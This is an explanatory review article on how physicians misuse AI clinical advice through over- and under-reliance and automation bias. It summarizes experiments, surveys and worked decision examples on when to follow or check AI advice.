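# Training physicians to question AI advice

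## AI advice in medicine and the two ways of misusing it

AI advice is any output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system meant to inform a clinical decision. It may be a number estimating how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a box around a spot on a mammogram, or a few paragraphs proposing a diagnosis. In nearly all uses, a physician still makes the decision and so has to judge the advice as well as the patient. Physicians can misuse the advice by acting on it when it is wrong or by dismissing it when it is right, and either mistake can harm the patient. Training in how to question AI advice aims to reduce both mistakes.

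AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on the quality of healthcare, describes the clinician's new role as that of a reviewer. Software increasingly drafts the diagnoses and patient messages that physicians used to write from scratch, and the physician accepts, rejects or revises the draft. This depends on people reviewing machine output carefully and consistently, which the agency notes they do not always do. They also have limited insight into how the system reached its output, though how much they can see depends on the form the advice takes.

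### What goes in, what comes out and what the physician can see

Risk scores and alerts come from a program that takes in vital signs, laboratory results, age, diagnoses and similar entries from the hospital's electronic record. The physician sees a number, or an alert when the number passes a threshold, sometimes with a short list of the entries that raised it. The screen rarely shows how often earlier alerts were right, and a clinician who sees alerts one patient at a time cannot easily work it out. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, describes the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. An independent evaluation on 38,455 hospitalizations later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians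 had been using it routinely without recognizing how poorly it performed.

It can be just as hard to see what a score measures. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez also reviews, examined a commercial algorithm that picks out patients who need extra care. Its designers had used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money goes to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help, and no physician could have spotted this flaw from an individual score. When the auditors simulated a version that measured illness directly, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

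For medical images such as mammograms, scans or live colonoscopy video, AI advice is a box around a suspicious spot or a grade for the image, such as the BI-RADS category that radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. A box is comparatively easy to check, since the physician can look at the same spot and form an opinion. The best evidence that AI advice helps also comes from image tasks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI marks on the live video raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

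It is much harder to see why the system marked one spot and not another. Some products add a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. Sánchez cautions that such explanations only approximate the model's computation, that a separate method produces them after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive heat map may therefore increase a physician's trust without helping them tell correct marks from wrong ones.

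A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in written language. A physician can type or paste in anything from a one-line question about a dose to a full account of a case. If the physician leaves out a relevant finding, the model usually has no other way of getting it. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, explain that these systems generate text from probabilistic patterns learned in training. The result can be coherent, relevant to the question and still false. Some products for clinicians add a search step. OpenEvidence, a platform popular in the United States, retrieves material from a curated set of sources and then composes an answer with explicit citations, according to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*.

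The physician therefore gets a lot to read, often including reasons for the conclusion. But those reasons are also generated text, and the physician cannot treat them as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Citations are more useful because the physician can open them. But *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for physicians, relays a warning from an editorial in the medical journal JAMA that a reference does not guarantee that the answer has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This could explain why LLMs have so far helped physicians less than marks on images have, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

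### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Advice in any form can be right or wrong, and the physician can follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects or ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good advice used | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Bad advice caught |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when a physician sends home a patient with sepsis because the risk score was low. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as when a physician closes a correct alert after seeing too many false ones that week. The patient is treated late in both cases. Sánchez points out that clinicians may also be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow an incorrect recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

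Under-reliance is harder to document than over-reliance. The best-known hint of it comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The researchers gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases and let a randomly chosen group consult GPT-4, an LLM released in 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Evidently, the physicians' answers left out much of what the model could have contributed. The researchers' proposed explanations include physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance in the strict sense. They also include clumsy prompting, in which case GPT-4 may never have given the physicians good advice. The trial did not test which explanation was correct.

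The table is easier to fill in afterwards than to use at the bedside, where the physician knows whether they are accepting the advice (the column) but not whether it is correct (the row). For the same reason, over-reliance is not always careless. How much to rely on advice depends on how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. A physician who follows a system with an excellent record will sometimes make a mistake by doing so, and may still have made the sensible choice given what anyone could have known at the time. A single answer can also belong in both rows. An LLM may name the right disease but recommend the wrong dose, and a physician who accepts the whole answer has both used good advice and over-relied on bad advice.

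### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Over-reliance is an outcome with several possible causes. The most studied is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Physicians show this bias when they stop looking for evidence once the AI gives an answer, even if the answer is right. They can also over-rely without it, if they examine the evidence thoroughly and are still misled by a plausible answer.

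Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is the commission error, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues provoked such errors in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read mammograms alongside BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made the suggested category wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, and even very experienced radiologists were correct far less often on those cases.

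An omission error is a mistake someone makes because the system failed to flag something. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks while the researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers found it less often with the AI marks than without them. Omission errors are hard to guard against because the screen shows no suggestion that might prompt a second look, and a busy reader can easily take an unmarked image as advice that there is nothing to find.

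These concepts come from 1990s research on pilots in automated cockpits and operators who supervised automated industrial processes. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because a warning system wrongly reports a fire, and an omission error by overlooking a real fault because no warning appeared. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later experiments and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. It linked this bias to complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. AHRQ adds that complacency grows when a system is highly reliable, so clinicians may stop catching errors because there are few to catch. It also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, and that carefully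 reviewing every output would use up part of the saving.

### How many physicians use AI advice, and how many have had training

Surveys of AI use in medicine mix clinical advice with paperwork, so their headline figures need to be broken down. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of these, 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13%. That second category probably includes many clinical decisions, since a physician who asks an LLM which drug the guidelines recommend could reasonably call the answer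 a summary.

Records of the questions clinicians ask support this. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis, published in JAMA in October 2026, of some 270 million questions that about 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that time. Just over half of the questions (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, most often treatment and management, while 13.9% concerned diagnosis. *When the answer will be there* (2026), on the blog Nonalgorithmic, gives further figures from the study. Physicians made up 556,200 of the clinicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their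 own specialty, where a wrong answer is hardest to recognize. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not examine whether the answers were correct or what happened to the patients.

AI use was initially lower among British general practitioners (GPs). When Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 of them in January 2025, 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20% a year before. Of those users, 27% had asked for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options, or roughly one in fifteen of all the GPs surveyed for each purpose. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports a larger poll of more than 2,100 GPs, in which 28% used AI tools. More than half of these users relied at least partly on tools they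 had found for themselves, such as ChatGPT, so their practices may have had little say in which systems they used or how.

Training has not kept up. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source. Among the rest, only 11% reported "a lot" (about 8% of all respondents), and 92% wanted more. These figures may overstate how well physicians are trained, because the survey counted any training from any source, including AI companies, and presumably even a session on how to operate a dictation tool. In Britain, 95% of the GPs whom Blease and colleagues surveyed had received no training in generative AI from their employer.

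Smaller surveys in individual specialties show a similar gap. *Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training* reports that about half of 81 surgical residents used an LLM at least once a month, while 97.5% had received no formal education or guidance on LLMs during their residency. All 25 respondents to *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, had used LLMs. Five had used them to support clinical decisions, and 22 had no formal AI training. *Digital health applications, telemedicine and large language models in dermatology* reports that 45% of dermatologists in Germany used LLMs professionally and 80% would welcome training in digital tools.

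More training would not necessarily help, since a course can change how much physicians trust AI without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a physician who cannot tell which are which follows 90% of them. The physician will follow 18 wrong suggestions and reject 8 right ones. If a lecture on AI errors makes the physician warier and they follow only 70%, they will follow 14 wrong suggestions and reject 24 right ones. The lecture has prevented four cases of over-reliance and created sixteen of under-reliance. A lecture praising AI would have the opposite effect, reducing under-reliance and increasing over-reliance.

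Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older research that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But their review appeared more than a decade before physicians began asking LLMs clinical questions, and it covered automation in general rather than courses designed for medicine. It therefore leaves open whether physicians can be taught to follow good advice and reject bad advice, instead of merely trusting AI more or less.

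## How wrong advice changes physicians' judgments

To measure how physicians respond to wrong advice, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong. Some insert errors into the advice (seeded errors), and others choose cases that a real AI system got wrong. They then compare physicians' answers on these cases with the answers physicians give after correct advice or without advice.

### Two experiments from 2023

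In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, 27 radiologists first read ten cases with correct suggestions from a supposed AI product, which gave them reason to trust it before they read the 40 test cases, some of which had wrong suggestions. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, RSNA's summary of the study, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, accuracy fell from 82% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

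These figures compare accuracy on mammograms with correct AI suggestions and on those with wrong ones. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, so the gap likely overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt them compared with having no AI. Still, the drop to below 20% means that inexperienced radiologists rarely overruled the system when it was wrong.

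Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed hospitalized patients from vignettes (short written cases). Some of the AI predictions came from systematically biased models, which repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, for instance whenever a patient is old. According to the summary in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), the biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations of how the model reached its prediction did not prevent this.

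### Cancers that the system did not mark

The radiologists in Dratsch's study made commission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), an eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers, deals mainly with omission errors. The ten readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial system. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. It had missed 14 cancers and marked suspicious spots in 14 women who had no cancer.

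On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their fixation rate on these cases fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, which seems too little to account for all the additional misses. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

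Wrong marks did much less damage. Among the 14 women without cancer whose mammograms the system had marked, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly found suspicious without AI. Only two did with AI, even though the system had placed three marks on it. The marks' low suspicion scores, 10% and 35%, may have reassured the readers. The researchers concluded that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, but not simply by adding marks, because readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

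The study was a small pilot. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order might have affected the comparison. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the researchers tested only one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI.

The same viewing habits can also help radiologists who read with AI marks. In the experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers interpreted as a more efficient search. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves time when the system is right, but radiologists may miss a cancer that the system failed to mark.

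### Trust that survives contrary evidence

Mammogram readers seldom learn immediately whether they were right, which makes a poor AI system hard to recognize. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice a poor system if they got immediate feedback. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI agent" had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

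The classification did not predict whether the drug would work. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, or 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

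| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and believed it worked better in them. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be considerably effective.

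The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the mistake. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then get better. The label would seem correct, but only because the physician had treated more of the patients who had it. Physicians could have discovered this by comparing only the treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels, but most apparently did not.

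The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the general public. They acknowledge that the task was artificial. The participants were anonymous online recruits who said they were doctors, and they had no patient histories. They also were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and the researchers think physicians might have given the recoveries more weight if they had known the classification was experimental.

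### Errors that physicians do catch

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive-care unit. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive-care physicians to assess six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, the physician chose a dose of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the prescription. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

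Several features of the set-up made this easier. The physicians settled on their own doses before seeing the advice, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the system on patients in real time. Above all, the unsafe doses were extreme. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings when the researchers tried the cases out on other doctors.

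Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but no more at the chart, the monitor, the patient or the system's explanations. They seem to have caught the errors by recognizing from what they already knew that the dose was implausible, without investigating further. This may not work for a dose that is wrong but looks reasonable.

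### Errors that come with good arguments

Wrong advice is harder to resist when it comes with a convincing argument. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group had no help, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw misleading explanations of similar length, many of which used true premises to support a false conclusion.

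According to *Study*, Solan's (2026) news report on the trial, students answered 21% of the questions correctly without help, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Students given misleading explanations chose the answer the explanation supported in 70% of their errors, compared with 25% for students without help. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.4 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence no longer indicated whether they were correct.

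The trial is probably close to a worst case. A score of 21% without help suggests that many of the students were guessing and had little knowledge to help them resist a persuasive argument. Every explanation given to the misled group was also entirely wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that real AI advice is more mixed.

Wrong advice can persuade specialists too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered written questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8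 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported the LLM.

Wrong advice may not have caused a physician's matching error, because physicians and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, designed a way to separate errors caused by the advice from those the physician would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses in the background without showing them to the physician.

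When physicians could see the assistant's advice, its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). But physicians also matched the assistant's mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where it was wrong while running in the background, hidden from them. Only the difference, about 17 percentage points, could reflect over-reliance on the advice, and the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Overall the assistant helped, and after statistical adjustment, physicians with AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, against 62.3% without it. The researchers chose hard cases and barred physicians from using any other reference source. Their affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

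Wrong advice also misleads physicians who think it comes from a person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays with written advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. According to the team's own summary, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, wrong advice misled all groups of physicians under either label. In the intensive-care simulation, a member of the research team playing the bedside nurse tried three times to talk each physician into accepting one of the unsafe recommendations, and 2 of the 38 gave in. Teaching physicians to distrust computers would therefore address only part of the problem.

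### How much experience protects

In most of these experiments, experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not eliminate it. In Dratsch's study, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among the less experienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong, and by about 37 among the most experienced. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar pattern in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which radiologists saw manipulated AI results. Junior radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of the manipulated cases. Heat maps reduced this to 20.0%, but even with heat maps, the most senior group made a biased decision in about one case in six.

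Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than years in practice. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice about chest X-rays affected internal and emergency physicians more than radiologists, who read such images for a living. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had practised for more than ten years on average, but their experience was no help with an invented drug, and they made the same error as the general public.

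More encouragingly, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance to the bad advice increased with clinical experience. In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Juniors also asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. If those requests count as catches, the two groups did about equally well, at 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Asking for help can apparently make up for inexperience if someone senior is available.

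Familiarity with AI offered no such protection. Previous involvement in AI research made no difference in the intensive-care simulation. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their trust in the particular system changed how strongly the labels swayed them. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still showed automation bias.

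The people most easily misled by wrong advice also tend to have the most to gain from right advice. In the Spanish consultations, the physicians who did worst alone improved by about 35 percentage points with AI, while the best showed no clear change. AI also helped most on the hardest cases, but on the easiest quarter physicians did about 8 points worse with it than without. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) likewise found that medical students benefited most where their own diagnoses were weakest, but that they did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. Simply warning juniors off AI would take help away from those who need it most.

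### Right advice that physicians reject

An experiment that focuses on wrong advice can reveal only over-reliance. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, looked for both over-reliance and under-reliance in six of their own experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. They recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time in nearly all the experiments.

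When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. They seldom gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice. Much more often, they kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing correct advice, and the odds that they kept it were about twice the odds that they changed it. The researchers conclude that under-reliance, which they call "disuse", is the more common and more consequential failure. Only the seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it.

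The researchers also calculated an overall score for appropriate reliance, which was 28%. This sounds worse than it is because, when the participant and the AI were both right from the start, the score counts the case as a success only if the participant became more confident.

The participants may have been stubborn partly because they had to answer before they saw the advice, and people tend to defend an answer they have already given. But the order cannot explain everything, since the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment followed the manipulated AI in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw its result first and in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after their own reading.

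Chanda and colleagues' results show that the accuracy of the system matters too. Their physicians also answered before seeing the advice. They failed to adopt the LLM's answer in 36% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and abandoned their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. But the LLM was usually right, so there were 171 cases of the first kind and only 48 of the second. The physicians therefore missed 61 correct answers through under-reliance and lost 17 through over-reliance. With a less accurate system, the same physicians could have lost more correct answers through over-reliance.

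The intensive-care physicians let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, but they also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. Not all of these 44 rejections were mistakes, since experts disagree on the best doses in sepsis and a physician may reasonably prefer a different safe dose.

### Why seeded errors do not estimate harm in practice

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to study how people respond to it, so they supply far more of it than a useful product would, or choose cases likely to produce it.

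| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 suggestions (24%) | Seeded by the researchers |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 mammograms (47%) | Real errors in specially chosen cases |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 recommendations (33%) | Seeded, with extreme doses |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations (38%) | Real errors on deliberately hard cases |
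| Teng and colleagues | All 25 explanations in one group | Seeded, with plausible arguments |
| Cabitza and colleagues | About 20% in most experiments | Mostly simulated AI |

These experiments estimate how often physicians err when the advice is wrong, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, and that the AI misses one cancer in five. If readers found those missed cancers 32 percentage points less often than they would alone, as in Taib and colleagues' study, they would miss about one more cancer for every 4,000 women because of the AI. In the large Swedish trial, screening with AI found between five and six more cancers for every 4,000 women. That gain is net of any cancers that readers overlooked because of the AI.

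The calculation assumes that physicians respond to errors in the clinic as they do in an experiment, which is doubtful. Forty of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer. In ordinary North American screening the proportion is about 0.4%, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rarer. Physicians may also become complacent. In an editorial on the mammography study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a system's good performance might not notice when a software update changes it. Both effects could make wrong advice more dangerous in practice than in the laboratory. But a physician in a clinic can often order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again. No one has measured the net effect of these differences.

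Studies that don't alter a real system's error rate give a better idea of the overall effect. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, points out that a week after the eye-tracking study, *Radiology* published another in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents looked for broken bones in children's X-rays, first alone and then with AI. With AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%, and the average number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100.

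## Why reliance should depend on the case

The same AI tool may be more accurate than the physician for some patients and less accurate for others, so no fixed level of trust can prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance. With conditional reliance, the physician instead follows, checks or rejects the tool's advice depending on how likely it is to be right in each case.

### What to weigh in a disagreement

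AI advice changes a decision only if it differs from what the physician would otherwise have done, so a rule for using it is mainly a rule for handling disagreements. The physician should compare their own chance of being right in this kind of case with the AI's, and weigh the harm each possible mistake would do. A further check is worth doing when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the money and time it takes and the delay it causes.

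Physicians should sometimes act on the less probable answer, because one kind of error can do more harm than the other. Suppose that missing a disease would do five times as much harm as treating a patient who does not have it. If the chance of disease is p, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 5p, and treating has an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so the physician should treat whenever the chance of disease is above about 17%. If the AI considers the disease absent and such advice is right four times in five, the chance of disease is still 20%, which is high enough to justify treatment.

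Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu likewise proposed a framework in 2026 in which reliance depends on how well the physician and the tool perform. By that standard, following advice that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a sign of automation bias.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of patients are common cases and the rest are unusual. An AI tool is right in 95% of the common cases and 70% of the unusual ones, while the physician is right in 85% of the common cases and 80% of the unusual ones.

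| | Common cases (80%) | Unusual cases (20%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follow the tool** | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| **Never follow it** | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| **Follow it in common cases only** | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The last row applies to a physician who always knows which kind of case they are facing. Suppose instead that they identify each kind correctly with probability s. In common cases, they follow the tool with probability s and their own judgment otherwise, so their accuracy in percent is 95s + 85(1 − s) = 85 + 10s. In unusual cases, they follow their own judgment with probability s and the tool otherwise, so it is 80s + 70(1 − s) = 70 + 10s. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives an overall accuracy of 82 + 10s percent.

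A physician who sorts by tossing a coin is therefore right 87% of the time, which is better than ignoring the tool but worse than always following it. The physician has to sort correctly 80% of the time just to match the accuracy of always following the tool, and perfect sorting would raise accuracy only two percentage points above that level.

The break-even rate equals the share of common cases because the tool's lead in common cases and the physician's lead in unusual ones are both 10 points. If 95% of patients were common cases, the physician would have to sort 95% of cases correctly to break even. The break-even rate falls when the tool does badly on unusual cases. If the tool were right in only 40% of them, sorting cases by coin toss would do as well as always following the tool.

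Mistaking a common case for an unusual one reduces accuracy as much as missing an unusual one. Among 1,000 patients, a physician who recognizes all 200 unusual cases gains 20 correct diagnoses, but loses 20 if she also mistakes 200 of the 800 common cases for unusual ones.

With the same numbers, if there are only two possible answers and the physician and the tool make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 224 of the 1,000 patients. The tool is right in 114 of the 148 disagreements over common cases (77%), and the physician is right in 48 of the 76 over unusual ones (63%). Unusual cases make up a third of the disagreements but only a fifth of the patients, so a disagreement makes it more likely that the case is unusual. But a physician who cannot tell whether the case is common or unusual should still side with the tool, which is right in 142 of the 224 disagreements.

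In practice, physicians' mistakes and the AI's are not independent. In the Spanish consultations, physicians often made the AI's mistake without having seen its advice, so agreement is less reassuring than the example implies. Physicians also don't usually know how often the tool is right for a given kind of patient, let alone how often they are. But they can often judge which of them is more likely to be right, and the example shows how sure they need to be before overriding a tool that is usually better.

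### When a check is worth its cost

In the treatment decision described earlier, one unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm. At a 20% chance of disease, treating has an expected harm of 0.8 and withholding treatment has an expected harm of 1.0, so treating is the better choice without further information. A test that gave a certain answer would remove the remaining 0.8, so it is worth doing if its downsides, including any harm from the delay, total less than 0.8. At a 1% chance of disease, withholding treatment has an expected harm of only 0.05, so the same test is worth at most 0.05. A test is worth nothing if no result could move the chance of disease across the 17% threshold, however much the physician would learn from it.

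In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) apply this reasoning to the physician's opinion. They prove that the value of consulting a human after the AI equals the expected loss from sticking with the AI's action once the human's opinion is known. If no opinion from the human would change the best action, consulting them has no value, even if they know a good deal that the AI does not.

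They then estimated how often this happens, using an AI model and five radiologists who had read the same 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. In the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading made no difference to the best action 11% of the time if a missed finding and a false alarm counted equally. The figure was 28% if a missed finding counted five times as much as a false alarm, and 97% if a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed finding. Only the assumed harms differed between these calculations. A large disagreement is therefore a poor guide to where checking will help, and time for checking is better spent on cases near the point where the decision would change.

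### Signs that call for more or less reliance

A tool's published accuracy is an average over the patients in its test, so it is a weaker guide for a pregnant patient if the test included no pregnant women, or for a village practice if the test took place in a university hospital. LLMs can also be sensitive to differences that should not matter. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) used a test based on 100 cases in which primary care physicians had asked specialists for advice. The researchers made ten variants of each case by changing details, such as the medical history, that specialists judged irrelevant to the right answer. Every model they tested did worse on the variants, although the decline was smaller for tools that search medical sources before answering than for general-purpose LLMs. A good answer to a tidy textbook case is therefore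 limited evidence that a tool will answer well when a patient with the same disease has a long and cluttered record.

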